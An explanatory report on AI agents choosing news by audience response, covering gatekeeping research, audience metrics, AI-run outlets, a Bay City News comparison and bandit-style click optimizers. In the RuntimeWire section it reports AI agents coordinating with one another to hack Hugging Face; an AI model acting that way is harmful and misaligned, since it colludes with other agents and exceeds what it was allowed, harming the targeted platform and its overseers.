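# AI agents that choose news by audience response: what coverage loses and what human editors can correct

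## How news is selected, and how audience measurement entered the process

News organizations receive far more information than they can publish, from wire agencies, press offices, courts, readers, rival outlets and their own reporters. Someone has to decide which few items become news, how much room each one gets and where it goes. Journalism scholars call this process gatekeeping, a term that covers both the decisions and the forces that shape them. For most of the past century, editors and reporters made these decisions. In 2025 and 2026, some outlets began to hand part of the process to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps, such as gathering, selecting and writing stories, without a person directing each step. Some of these agents work from records of what readers click on, finish and share, and the worry is that public information will drift toward whatever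 is popular. One safeguard is an editor who reviews the result before publication. How much that editor can correct is in dispute, and the dispute goes back to 1950s research on people who chose stories from those they received through a news channel.

### Mr. Gates and his box of rejects

The idea of gatekeeping comes from research on food. During the Second World War, the psychologist Kurt Lewin wanted to know why American families ate what they did and how to change it. His team interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), Lewin argued that because a family eats most of the food that reaches its table, the main question is how food gets there. It travels through channels, such as the shop or the garden, and each channel has several steps. A person Lewin called the gatekeeper decides whether food enters a channel and whether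 it moves from one step to the next.

Lewin also described forces at each gate. A high price discourages a housewife from buying a good cut of meat, but once she has paid it, the same price makes her take care that the meat gets eaten. Similarly, an investigation that will take a reporter three months is hard to approve, but very hard to drop after the three months of work. Lewin himself saw the parallel with news, and *Gatekeeping Theory* (Shoemaker and Vos, 2009) quotes a later version of his work that extends the scheme to "the traveling of a news item through certain communication channels." He also allowed that impartial rules might control a gate in place of a person, a possibility that matters much more in a newsroom with ranking software than it did in the 1940s.

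David Manning White, who had been Lewin's research assistant at the University of Iowa, applied the scheme to a newspaper. His *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964) is a study of one wire editor, whom he called Mr. Gates, at a morning paper that sold about 30,000 copies in an industrial Midwestern city. Mr. Gates was in his mid-40s, had some 25 years in journalism, and picked the national and international news for the front page from the copy of three agencies. For one week in February 1949 he kept every dispatch he rejected in a box beside his desk, and when his pages were done, at one o'clock, he wrote on each one why he had rejected it.

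About 12,400 column inches of copy reached Mr. Gates that week, and he used 1,297, roughly a tenth. White sorted his reasons for rejecting stories into two groups. In 423 cases, Mr. Gates had judged the event not worth reporting. His notes on these included "not interesting", "trivial", "B.S.", "propaganda" and "he's too Red." In another 910 cases, he was choosing among reports he might have run, and he rejected 640 of those because of space or the hour. A story with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven could be worthless at eleven, when the page was nearly full.

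Nearly half of the reasons Mr. Gates wrote down concern room on the page, and an editor with different prejudices would have had about the same amount of room. This suggests that news selection was less subjective than White thought. White did have some grounds for calling it "highly subjective." When asked about his prejudices, Mr. Gates listed President Truman's economics, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome."

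Gieber (1956) studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin and found them passive, "caught in a strait jacket of mechanical details." Whitney (1982) cites a study by Gold and Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press circuit. Gold and Simmons ranked the categories of news by how much the wire supplied and again by how much each paper printed, and the rankings agreed at .915, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure covers only categories, so two editors could match on it and still print quite different stories. Still, it suggests that editors who believe they are choosing the news may mostly be passing on the proportions set by the wire service. Mr. Gates departed somewhat further from his supply. Human-interest copy made up 35 percent of what he received and 23 percent of what he ran, while national politics made up 14.5 percent of what he received and 15.8 percent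 of what he ran.

Reese and Ballinger (2001) conclude in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* that White overstated his editor's power. Mr. Gates chose from three news agencies' versions of much the same list of stories. He could reject any story on the list but could not add one that the agencies had missed.

### Five levels of influence

One editor's taste explains little about why news turns out as it does, so other influences must matter. Shoemaker and Vos sort the possible influences into five levels, and Mr. Gates's week illustrates most of them.

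The individual level covers the gatekeeper's own background, beliefs and habits of thought. The level of routines covers deadlines, page sizes, fact-checking methods and customary ideas about the audience. Dropping a story because the page is already full at eleven o'clock is an example. The organizational level covers ownership and company culture. Mr. Gates, for instance, admitted that he liked stories slanted to fit his paper's editorial policies. The level of social institutions covers outside pressure from governments, advertisers, sources, audiences and other media. The social system is the surrounding culture, which in 1949 America made "too Red" a sufficient reason to discard a dispatch.

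Audience measurement belongs to more than one of these levels. It starts as outside pressure from readers and advertisers, and becomes a routine once a newsroom checks the figures every morning. Vos (2015), in *Gatekeeping in Transition*, warns against explaining news by one or two large causes such as profit, because journalists' habit of independent judgment holds the profit motive in check. An agent that replaces journalists in choosing news takes over the decisions where that check operated.

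Some scholars think the gatekeeping model is out of date because the internet has no fixed number of pages, and a story that one outlet rejects can appear on a thousand others. Vos offers the 2008 financial crisis as a counterexample. Social media and comment sections already existed, and people who had seen the fraud were complaining to the authorities, yet their warnings reached no sizable audience and coverage stayed remarkably uniform. He grants that one case can mislead. A simpler reply is that only storage became unlimited, while a home page still has one top position and readers have no more time than before.

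### Where a story can be lost

White studied only the decision to run or reject copy that other people had already written. Most stories pass through several other decisions before and after that one. In 1922 the columnist Walter Lippmann had described a newspaper as the product of "a whole series of selections," covering which items to print and their position, length and emphasis. Suppose a county water authority awards a large contract without rival bids, and household charges will rise to pay for it.

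The story may go unnoticed because nobody reads the authority's agenda, or because the software that scans for news does not cover the authority's website. If an editor does notice it, she still has to assign it, and the only reporter who could cover it may be at a trial. Once a draft exists, someone must choose it over the other drafts of the day. The framing can then obscure the main point, as when the piece runs as advice on cutting your water bill and mentions the contract in the ninth paragraph. Finally, placement determines whether the story leads the site at breakfast or appears at the bottom late at night.

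Coverage can be lost in two more ways after publication. Online, an editor or a program can take a story down or move it off the home page within the hour, which researchers call de-selection, whereas a printed front page stayed the same until the next morning. Newsrooms may also fail to follow up a story, such as when the water contract comes up for renewal in two years.

A researcher can count rejected drafts, as White counted the contents of the box, but a story missed because nobody opened an agenda leaves no draft to count. In the final edit, a person reviews an agent's output just before publication. By then, stories have already been noticed and assigned, and usually most of the selection is done. The editor therefore works from a shortlist, the stories that the agent has put forward out of all the candidates.

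AI agents also filter heavily. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) gave 50 journalism tasks, from checking a claim to investigative research, to four agents of different design, all running on the same language model. The simplest design, a single model working straight through the task, rejected 71.7 percent of its sources. The researchers call this a parallel to classic human gatekeeping, but the parallel is loose, because Mr. Gates was discarding stories and the agent was discarding sources for a story it had already been told to write. Another of their observations may matter more to newsrooms. Agents built from ready-made software frameworks filtered sources inside layers of code that the researchers could not follow, so they could not review the rejected sources afterward.

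### What the public needs and what it wants

Gatekeepers also need some idea of whom they are choosing for. The sociologist Michael Schudson distinguished three models, which iMediaEthics' *Scholars on Blogging* summarizes. Under the trustee model, journalists decide as professionals what citizens ought to know in a democracy. Under the market model, journalists supply what readers and advertisers want. Under the advocacy model, they promote a cause. Working editors rarely hold only the trustee view or only the market view. Mr. Gates thought his readers were entitled to both "news that pleases them" and "news that informs them," and he saw no conflict.

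*Deciding What's News* (Gans, 1979) is the best account of journalists acting as trustees. It draws on the sociologist's observation of two American network news programs and two newsmagazines. Gans had expected commercial employees to keep their audience in mind, but he found that they knew little about it. They wrote for their superiors and themselves, assuming that whatever bored them would bore everyone. They believed they owed the public what it needed, as a doctor might, and feared what would follow if anyone asked the public what it wanted. The fear had some basis, because when researchers at one network showed news films to a sample of viewers, the viewers preferred topics close to their own lives over important national and international news.

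Still, Gans's trustees represented the audience poorly. They thought it was better educated and better off than it was, and only one television journalist he met correctly saw it as mainly working-class. Nobody had appointed them or could easily correct them. Any defense of editors' judgment against audience data has to account for how badly these journalists misjudged their audience.

McManus (1995) points out in *A Market-Based Model of News Production* that readers are only one of the markets in commercial news. Advertisers, investors and sources shape it as well, so "giving people what they want" does not specify which people. He also argues that news does not meet the minimum conditions under which economists expect a market to benefit society. One difficulty is that readers cannot want a story about a water contract they have never heard of.

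### From the mailbag to the live dashboard

Publishers measured audiences long before editors paid attention to the results. Zamith (2018), in *Quantified Audiences in News Production*, describes three waves of audience measurement. In the 1930s, advertisers short of money demanded proof that their advertisements worked, and news organizations began to survey readers systematically. Editors were confident in their professional independence and largely kept the results from influencing the news pages. In the 1970s, computers made larger studies possible, consultants offered advice on attracting viewers, and managers wanted audience data.

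Gans found that journalists in that decade resisted audience research. They disliked statistics, distrusted small samples, and suspected that executives would use the research to push for more sensational news. One top editor complained that, according to studies, the most popular cover was a pretty girl on a red background, and asked how often he could run that. A better-founded objection was that researchers could describe recurring patterns, while an editor had to decide about a particular story that night. By 1978 the resistance was weakening. The network researchers whom Gans followed had won some trust, partly because they had stopped making recommendations, and younger producers wanted data to test their decisions.

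The web removed the practical objections to measuring audiences. From the early 2000s, cheap automatic systems could record what every visitor did, rather than just a sample, and report on a single story while it was still on the page. Falling advertising income also made newsrooms much less willing to refuse measurement. Caitlin Petre studied newsrooms and their software suppliers between 2011 and 2015 for the Tow Center, a journalism research center. She found that 80 percent of the most-visited American publishers were clients of one supplier, Chartbeat, which offered a dashboard, a screen of constantly updated figures designed for journalists.

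Newsrooms with the same dashboard used it very differently. Zamith's 2018 review found that audience numbers had become far more prominent in journalism but were not driving it. *How Journalists Imagine Their Readers*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), found that journalists with analytics tools still formed their picture of the audience largely from colleagues and sources.

### Automating, measuring and optimizing

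An audience metric is a number recorded from reader behavior, such as clicks, reading time, shares or subscriptions gained. Click-through rate, a common one, is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the site showed it. Engagement means what readers measurably do with an item, not what they say they value or what serves them. Zamith notes that two analytics systems may calculate "engagement" differently. He adds that such systems record behavior, so anyone reading the figures can only infer beliefs and attitudes. A long reading time may mean that the reader was absorbed, found the article confusing, or left the page open while doing something else.

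An optimizer is the part of a system that picks the option it predicts will score highest on a given measure. An engagement-optimizing agent is one whose makers or operators have trained it, ranked its options or written its instructions so that its choices raise audience metrics.

Automating selection, using audience metrics and optimizing for them are three separate practices, and a newsroom can do any one of them largely without the others. An agent that publishes a summary of every planning decision above a certain value automates selection without using audience data. An editor who sees readers abandoning a budget story at the third paragraph and rewrites that paragraph is using a metric, but not to decide whether the budget matters. A newsroom can also optimize for metrics without automating selection. Gawker Media, a network of blogs that Petre studied, paid bonuses based on how many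 visitors its sites drew and publicly ranked its writers by traffic.

Arguments about AI in newsrooms go wrong when they treat evidence about one of these practices as evidence about another. Kraishan and colleagues tested automated selection. Their agents had tools for searching the web and judging sources but no audience data, so the results help explain how agents filter news but don't show how popularity influences selection. The journalists Gans studied had ratings but chose not to be guided by them. An engagement-optimizing agent combines automated selection, audience data and a rule to pick the stories with the highest predicted engagement. Somebody in the organization chose that rule as a separate decision. The same agent could report yesterday's clicks to the editor and rank today's stories by something else.

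## News outlets where AI agents choose the stories

About 30 news outlets worldwide now leave most of their reporting, writing and checking to AI agents, according to Jindex.ai, a database built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. Kahn (2026) interviewed five people who run such outlets in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States for *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, published by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. Established publishers have also added agents to newsrooms that still employ reporters. Few of these organizations have explained whether or how audience figures affect which stories are chosen, and most describe rules about evidence, topic or tone. The clearest example of an agent that uses past results is at the publisher of the Daily Mail, where it suggests angles to journalists, who still choose the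 stories.

### Redazione Zero

No human selects or approves stories before they appear on Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, described the process to Kahn. Every morning, two agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news independently. Automated checks filter the results, and the system then picks stories and writes them up under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers check the facts and can block an article. Another agent then writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

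That editorial resembles the notes Mr. Gates wrote on the dispatches he rejected, except that he was explaining his own decisions, while here one agent explains choices that other parts of the system made. A language model can produce a plausible reason for a choice even if that reason played no part in it.

Salmeri uses the charter to ban crime and court reporting, medical advice, dosage information, and any article that identifies a minor. Because he answers for whatever the system publishes, he put the strictest rules where his "responsibility is greatest."

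The crime ban also excludes a subject that readers reliably click on, though Salmeri doesn't give this as a reason for it. An agent trained on clicks would tend to move crime stories higher on the page, which Redazione Zero's agents can't do. But the same rule excludes the trials of public officials. If prosecutors charged the head of the water authority over the contract awarded without rival bids, the site could report the contract but not the trial.

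No step in the workflow Salmeri described uses reader behavior. Human review comes after publication. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri decides on corrections and withdrawals. These details come from *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of the Reuters Institute feature. The trade site Media Copilot drafted the summary with AI, and an editor checked it. Salmeri's site had published four corrections by October 2026. Reader complaints are a poor way to fix omissions, because a reader can challenge only an article that exists.

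Salmeri at least puts his name to the result. *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie* (2026), from a local news site in Ferrara, describes another Italian portal without human journalists. Its correspondent for the province, Martina Fogli, is an AI invention, so readers can't ask her why the portal didn't cover a story. The national journalists' union complained to Agcom, the communications regulator.

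### RuntimeWire

Ryan Merket, who has spent two decades in technology startups, launched the American outlet RuntimeWire in May 2026. It became known for a story it published that August, when OpenAI staff disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that more than 1,200 of the company's AI agents had communicated with each other to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference but published the news three hours before Wired did.

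Merket found the story himself. 商傳媒's *AI驅動新聞網站搶先揭露科技消息 人機協作模式引發媒體業討論* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports, traces the tip to a photograph OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted on X. A QR code in the picture led to the live captions of a talk. Merket fed the transcript to his system, which checked it against the list of speakers, official materials and records of earlier incidents. He told Kahn that he himself judged the disclosure newsworthy. The first version went up about six minutes after he supplied the transcript.

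On an ordinary day, software finds more of the news. Daily Baltic's *AI news outlet beat human journalists to hacking story* (2026), relaying a commentary for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, describes a system that continuously searches sources for signs of new events. Agents then interpret the material, write articles and check facts, and the system assesses the risk of publishing a surprising finding. RuntimeWire says its process begins and ends with people. Merket's account differs slightly, since he lists "deciding what can be published automatically" among his duties. Presumably some stories are published before anyone has read them, and the human role at the end is that Merket, whose byline is on every article, answers for mistakes.

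Merket says the outlet holds a story if the evidence is thin, if nobody can verify the account, or if a central fact has no attributable source. These are tests of accuracy, and far more stories could pass them each day than a small outlet would want to run. It is less clear how the system ranks the stories that pass. RuntimeWire counts its readers, and its articles drew more than 118,000 views in July, but that doesn't mean it uses those counts to choose stories.

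### Thresholds and reviewers at local outlets

Moj Kraj, in Croatia, comes closer to using a numerical cutoff. It covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources, and its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores drafts on factors that include neutrality. Of roughly 100 drafts a day, 20 to 30 clear the threshold, Abu-Fadel reports. Ranking by predicted clicks also needs a score and a cutoff, so Jauk could replace neutrality with predicted clicks and hardly change the rest of the software. Readers might not notice for weeks. The 70 or 80 drafts that fail each day are also the nearest modern equivalent of Mr. Gates's box, because a researcher could read them and compare them with what ran.

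The Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items compiled from other sites' feeds, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting. He considers those drafts about 90 percent ready. Olivier Robichaud, editor-in-chief of Montreal's Journal Métro and the only person the outlet has hired, verifies each AI draft before it runs. He can reject a draft, but an editor working alone has little time to look for stories the agents didn't draft.

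All of these operations are small, and what outsiders know about them comes mostly from the people who built them.

### Agents inside established publishers

Mediahuis, a Belgian newspaper group, is testing a chain of AI agents on what it regards as routine news. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, described the experiment in April 2026. One agent may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts copy, and others handle fact-checking and legal review. A human editor then reads the output and makes the final decision. Reporters don't work on these stories, which leaves them free for the investigations and narratives that Mediahuis calls "signature journalism."

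Aspen Digital doesn't report what the scanning agent looks for or whether it has any audience data, so the Mediahuis example is evidence only that a large publisher will automate story selection. Parliamentary coverage also doesn't seem routine. In a feed, a committee amendment that changes who may bid for public contracts looks much like the dozens around it, and the editor at the end of the chain reads only what the scanning agent passed on.

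Agents can also add to public-affairs news. According to Aspen Digital, the Norwegian publisher Mediehuset Tromsø used agents to find patterns in a local housing crisis that would have taken reporters weeks to find by hand.

Other large publishers give agents less of a role in choosing stories. Opy Morales, director of AI strategy at Infobae, one of the most widely read Spanish-language news sites, told Aspen Digital that a human editor must review every output before publication. But the tasks he lists are transcribing audio, reformatting long documents and checking search optimization, so the editors are reviewing text rather than story choices. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes News Agent, which combines archive search, stylebook checks and document analysis. Between February and mid-June 2026, more than 100 Times journalists put about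 4,500 questions of their own choosing to a related tool for searching the Epstein files.

Mail iQ, which belongs to Daily Mail publisher DMG Media, comes closest to an engagement-optimizing agent. Twipe's *3 Examples of AI Agents Used in News Organizations* (2026), a secondhand account from a company that sells software to publishers, describes a master agent that manages several others. One checks drafts against the house style, one writes search headlines and tags, and one produces social media posts. A "newsroom intelligence" agent points journalists to timely opportunities. The performance agent analyzes historical data and live trends, and suggests story angles and additions.

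Journalists at the Mail can ignore these suggestions, but the performance agent can reach them before they have settled on a story's main point, well ahead of the final edit. A reporter writing about the water contract might learn from it that household bills do well with readers and procurement does badly. Leading with bills is a fair choice, but it leaves the missing rival bids near the bottom of the story.

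It is unknown how strongly Mail iQ pulls coverage toward popular angles. Twipe doesn't explain which results count as good performance or give a figure for how often journalists take the tool's advice. It does report that DMG's social media teams now produce more than 300 items a day, and that each takes under a minute, down from five.

Twipe also describes Videofy, an agent at the Scandinavian publisher Schibsted that does make choices. It monitors published articles, selects the ones suitable for a short video, writes the script, adds pictures and a synthetic voice, and sends the result to editors for approval. Since the articles are already published, the agent is deciding which stories get more attention. Twipe doesn't specify whether "suitable" means visual, important or likely to draw viewers, though it introduces the product by saying that video drives engagement.

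### The Bay City News experiment

Very few newsrooms have published a comparison of the stories an agent and their editors picked from the same pool. Bay City News, a regional service that works like a local Associated Press, published one after a podcast experiment in the second half of 2025. Its reporters cover 13 counties in and around the San Francisco Bay Area and produce about 30 original stories a day. Editors were already picking the best of these for written roundups. For the podcast, an agent running on Google's Gemini model also picked stories, and a synthetic voice read the script.

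Editors had instructions to pick six to ten stories that had appeared since the previous roundup, with the most important news from most parts of the Bay Area. They were to trim each story to three to five paragraphs and put something fresh and forward-looking at the top. The instructions included the line "Try not to make it too crime heavy." The job took about an hour, usually toward the end of a shift.

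Bay City News gave the Gemini agent a 24-hour block of stories and a prompt to choose five or six, prioritizing the "most newsworthy and relevant" for the broadcast date. The agent had to merge several updates on one event into a single item, write concisely, and keep a neutral tone without opinion or sensationalism. Bay City News did not ask for popular stories or supply click data.

The editors' and the agent's selections had relatively little in common. Editors chose crime much more often than the agent did, even after the newsroom adjusted for the editors' roundups having more stories. Editors also leaned toward dramatic headlines and very local items. The agent often picked less sensational stories with more history and context. It left out a routine weather forecast but kept a story about a weather event.

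Bay City News had expected to adjust the prompt, but its staff instead wondered whether they should rewrite the instructions to the editors. They also noted that readers say they want nuance and context but click on crime and disaster. An editor who has learned this can choose stories for clicks without any optimizer, so editors may not pull an agent's choices back toward public-affairs news.

However, the comparison is shaky because the editors chose more than twice as many stories as the agent. They compiled two roundups a day, each from the previous 12 hours, and highlighted about 15 stories in all. The agent compiled one roundup from the previous 24 hours, with six or seven stories. The editors therefore chose about half of the stories available each day, and the agent a little over a fifth. Even if the editors had also chosen every story on the agent's list, the agent would have missed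 more than half of theirs. An agent choosing at random would have matched them on about three stories a day, so a small overlap is meaningful only if it is well below that.

The difference in volume may also explain some of the crime gap. Someone who has to fill 15 places from 30 stories, spread over several regions, will end up running ordinary police news that someone with six places can skip. The agent also combined similar items, once merging an apartment fire in San Jose and a business fire in Oakland into one story. Such merging lowers the count for a category without dropping the subject.

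At least one apparent lapse in the agent's judgment was a matter of timing. The quality control editor complained that the agent had used a "random statewide education story" and missed two local ones, about playground renovations in San Francisco and a special election in Sausalito. Both local stories dated from between 11:30 and 11:40 p.m., earlier than anything in the agent's material.

The project's engineers said the agent favored stories about failing institutions. In September it followed the breakdowns of the BART rail system almost daily, including the apologies, technical causes and funding gaps, and it covered the votes and reports behind the ouster of the San Mateo County sheriff. Between August and November it returned repeatedly to the region's conflict with the federal government. The engineers found the resulting tone "slightly alarmist" and thought the agent was weaker at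 showing the full range of life in the region. They saw a deliberate story arc in the coverage, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt supplied one day's stories at a time and the federal government was making a lot of news that autumn.

The newsroom considered handing the roundup to the agent, which would free an hour of an editor's day. Checking each podcast and logging its errors still took 30 to 40 minutes. The web producer who did much of that checking found almost no factual errors and came to trust the AI more than he had expected. His trust in its accuracy was reasonable, but the AI could still choose the wrong stories.

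Nobody outside the newsroom judged which selection served readers better, and listeners sent little feedback because the podcast stayed in a test area of the website. Bay City News plans to repeat the experiment. It could test the effect of audience metrics directly by giving the same agent the same 30 stories twice, once with the original prompt and once with a record of what readers clicked.

### Testing a model's sense of news

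An agent could also be bad at recognizing news before it uses any audience data. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, tested this on a narrow beat, the use of generative AI in newsrooms. They wrote a prompt based on the news values of timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience. Three of the researchers read 20 trade articles and found 75 examples of newsrooms using AI. Five OpenAI models had to find the same examples and rate each one's newsworthiness from 1 to 5.

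The models were good at finding the examples and worse at rating them. The best, o3, found 72 of the 75 and added seven that the researchers had not counted. All five models rated items higher on average than people did. Depending on the model, 14 to 46 percent of ratings matched the rounded human average, and 72 to 92 percent came within one point of it. Coming within one point is easy on a five-point scale, since a program that always answered 3 would do so for every item that people rated 2, 3 or 4.

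The researchers next ran o3 for a week on live articles from Google Alerts. It processed 89 articles and extracted 274 examples, and each run cost about 15 cents. One of the researchers, who reports on this beat, rated a random sample of 20. The average ratings were close, 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter, but their ratings matched exactly on only about 27 percent of items and were within a point on 47 percent.

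The items o3 rated higher than the reporter did were vague, such as "AI-driven investigative tools," and might have become interesting after more reporting. It rated items lower when it undervalued practical impact compared with technical novelty. In a general newsroom, the same tendency could lead it to rank a water authority's plan to "explore smart leak detection" above a signed contract with a stated price. However, o3 and the reporter both gave high ratings to three items in the sample that were new to the reporter, who covers the subject professionally.

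Twenty items and one reporter are a small basis for conclusions, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The low agreement among people is a more lasting problem, because a better model can't match a standard that people don't share. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three human raters scored between 0.03 and 0.29 with one another. The same problem affects the Bay City News result, because two of its editors working separately might also have produced quite different roundups, and the experiment had no second human selection to compare.

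An agent's prompt can also lead it to favor popular stories, even if it has no access to audience data. This can happen when the prompt describes news in terms of traditional values such as controversy and general appeal, which are also fair predictors of what people click on.

Kraishan and colleagues, by contrast, tested how agents choose sources rather than stories. They ran each of four designs once on every task, for 200 runs in all. Only the single-model design recorded the sources it consulted, so the 71.7 percent rejection rate applies to that design alone. On average, it consulted 15 sources and cited about four. Most rejections came early, as the agent never opened 55 percent of the sources in full. It cited high-authority sources more often than general news, and general news more often than personal blogs.

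Of four designs compared, the one with separate researcher, writer and editor agents cited the fewest sources, 2.5 per task. It also scored highest on accuracy, at 84.7 percent, but the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. Adding an editor agent may therefore reduce the number of sources without reliably improving accuracy.

All four designs cited Wikipedia more than any other site. News outlets supplied about half of the citations, and government sources supplied between 10 and 15 percent. This suggests that an agent might look first at Wikipedia and news outlets, and might miss a contract that appears only in the authority's own agenda.

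## How an optimizer turns reader behavior into a ranking of stories

An agent that favors popular stories needs to estimate how popular each one will be. A language model can guess from the text, but large news sites and social media platforms do this more dependably by showing stories to readers, counting the clicks and adjusting what they show. An agent can use software that does this as one of its tools, and a newsroom can run it on a home page without an agent. Simple arithmetic explains how a modest difference in popularity can become a huge difference in how many people see a story.

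### Log, estimate, rank, show, update

The site logs every impression, meaning one display of a headline to one reader, along with the time, the position on the page and whether the reader clicked. The software then divides each story's clicks by its impressions to estimate its click-through rate. It sorts the stories by that estimate, with the highest at the top, and logs what the next readers do. It then uses the new entries to update the estimates and sorts the stories again, perhaps every few minutes or once a day.

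Impressions, the number of times the site displays a story, matter as much as clicks. A story with 30 clicks from 1,000 impressions has a click-through rate of 3 percent, while one with 40 clicks from 4,000 impressions has a rate of 1 percent.

Social platforms need extra stages because they have so much to sort. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports about 400 million new posts a day on Twitter, now X, of which a user reads a few hundred at most. The platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each person and ranks only those. It ranks them by predicted engagement because the platform's broader aim, keeping people entertained so that they see more advertising, is too general to determine which post to show next. On a news home page, reporters and editors have usually done the earlier stages by hand, so the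 software only has to order a few dozen finished articles.

### The bandit method

When software ranks stories purely by past clicks, a story that starts badly drops down the page and gets few further impressions, so the software collects too little data to correct its estimate. Suppose a site shows two new stories 100 times each, and each view has a 3 percent chance of a click for a crime story and a 1 percent chance for a council budget story. The budget story has a 37 percent chance of getting no clicks in those 100 views, and even the crime story has a 5 percent chance. Software that always showed the current leader could therefore drop a strong story because of an unlucky start.

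Statisticians call this the bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to spend coins to find out which pays best, and loses money on the poor ones. A bandit method on a news site mostly shows the story with the best results so far and sometimes tries the others. The simplest version reserves a fixed share of impressions for testing and divides it evenly among all the stories.

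Suppose the crime and budget stories compete for one slot that gets 10,000 views. If the optimizer sets aside 10 percent of the views for testing, each story gets 500 test views, and the crime story, as the leader, gets the other 9,000.

| Rule | Views of crime story | Views of budget story | Clicks on crime story | Clicks on budget story | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
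| 10 percent testing | 9,500 | 500 | 285 | 5 | 290 |
| Crime story only | 10,000 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

These figures assume that the software correctly ranks the crime story first from the start. That is a fair simplification here because, once each story has had about 400 impressions, the crime story will be ahead roughly 98 times out of 100. Testing yields ten fewer clicks than showing only the crime story, but it would let the software detect a sudden rise in interest in the budget story.

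Compared with an even split, the bandit method raises total clicks by 45 percent and cuts the budget story's readers from 50 to five. The crime story is three times as popular but gets 19 times as many views, because the rule gives nearly all views to whichever story is ahead, however small its lead. If readers clicked the budget story 2.9 percent of the time, it would still end up with 500 views, and the site would gain only four or five clicks over an even split. The software also couldn't be confident that it had the right leader. After 500 views each, the better of two stories this close would be ahead only slightly more than half the time, and reaching 98 percent confidence would take about 230,000 views each.

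More refined methods, such as Thompson sampling, handle close contests better. Thompson sampling shows each story in proportion to the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best, so two nearly equal stories would share the slot for a long time. But the council budget story's share of views would shrink toward zero as evidence against it accumulates, instead of staying at 5 percent.

### Position on the page and stories with no record

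The example has one slot, so every reader sees whichever story is in it. On a real home page, many people never scroll far, so a story's logged click rate depends on its position as well as its appeal. Suppose only one reader in five gets as far as the twelfth slot, where an editor has put the budget story. If 3 percent of the people who see the headline click on it, the logged rate will be 0.6 percent. Software that ranks by the logged rate will leave the story in twelfth place, where its rate will probably be low again the next day, and the ranking will seem correct.

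Engineers can correct for this by occasionally shuffling stories at random to measure how visibility falls with position, then dividing each story's click rate by the visibility of its position. In the example, 0.6 percent divided by one fifth gives the true 3 percent. The correction requires a record of where each story appeared. If a newsroom gives a language-model agent only yesterday's click totals and asks for more of what did well, the agent would partly be repeating yesterday's placement decisions and presenting them as what readers want.

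New stories are a harder case, because a story with no impressions has no click-through rate. Engineers call this the cold start problem, and the usual solution is to start with an estimate based on similar stories. Suppose earlier council stories averaged 1 percent, and the software gives that average the weight of 200 impressions. A new story then reports that the water authority awarded its contract without rival bids, and 4 percent of readers who see it would click. After 50 real impressions and two clicks, the software's estimate is 1.6 percent. The story needs about 400 impressions before its estimate passes the crime story's 3 percent. If the two stories are the only candidates and 10 percent of page views are split evenly between them for testing, that takes 8,000 page views. With 50 candidates, it takes 200,000, and the morning's readers may have gone by then.

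Borrowing a figure from similar stories is sensible on average, since most council stories are like earlier ones, but it underrates the exceptional story in a dull category. An editor who reads the draft can see at once that the missing bids are unusual, and a language model might also notice. A system that works only from click records can't detect this until readers respond. An agent choosing which stories to write has no click records for any candidate, so it has to rely entirely on how similar stories did in the past.

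### An editor against an algorithm on a German home page

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, tested similar software against editors at one of Germany's largest news outlets, which has more than 20 million visitors a month and no paywall. The trial ran from December 2017 until the following spring. Each time readers visited the site or returned after half an hour of inactivity, software randomly assigned them to one of two home pages. One was arranged by the editors and was the same for everyone. On the other, the editors kept the first three places, and an algorithm filled the fourth with whichever of the roughly 80 articles on the page it predicted that reader was most likely to click. The algorithm typically moved its chosen article up ten places. The outlet did not tell readers about the experiment.

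The algorithm used a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News, not a bandit. The method scores narrow categories of news rather than single stories, so it largely avoids the cold start problem for new articles. In simplified form, a category's score is its share of everyone's recent clicks multiplied by a measure of the reader's own taste. That measure compares the reader's past clicks with the public's, so a reader who gives football three times the usual share of clicks gets a 3 for football. The software then averages this measure with a fixed number of imaginary clicks at the neutral value of 1.

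Suppose the algorithm adds ten imaginary clicks to each reader's history, and that football currently draws 5 percent of all clicks and coalition talks draw 10 percent. A newcomer has no past clicks, so football scores 0.05, the talks score 0.10, and the algorithm picks an article on the talks. A regular reader has 90 past clicks, with three times the usual interest in football and half the usual interest in the talks. For this reader, football scores 0.14 and the talks score 0.055, so the algorithm picks an article on football.

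The average gain was small. The fourth slot drew about 28 clicks per 1,000 sessions, and the algorithm added roughly one, which is the 4 percent increase that Claussen and colleagues report. That increase applies only to returning readers, because it comes from comparing each reader's sessions under the algorithm with the same reader's sessions under the editors. It excludes about 17 million of the 155 million sessions, which came from people who appeared only once and about whom the algorithm had the least data. In a simple comparison of all sessions, the algorithm drew 1.1 percent fewer clicks than the editors.

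The choice between the two figures matters because Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, made it without a public plan, registering the trial more than a year after it ended. They had a sound reason to prefer the comparison within readers, which shows how the effect changes as personal data accumulates, but a publisher deciding whether to buy such a system would want both figures.

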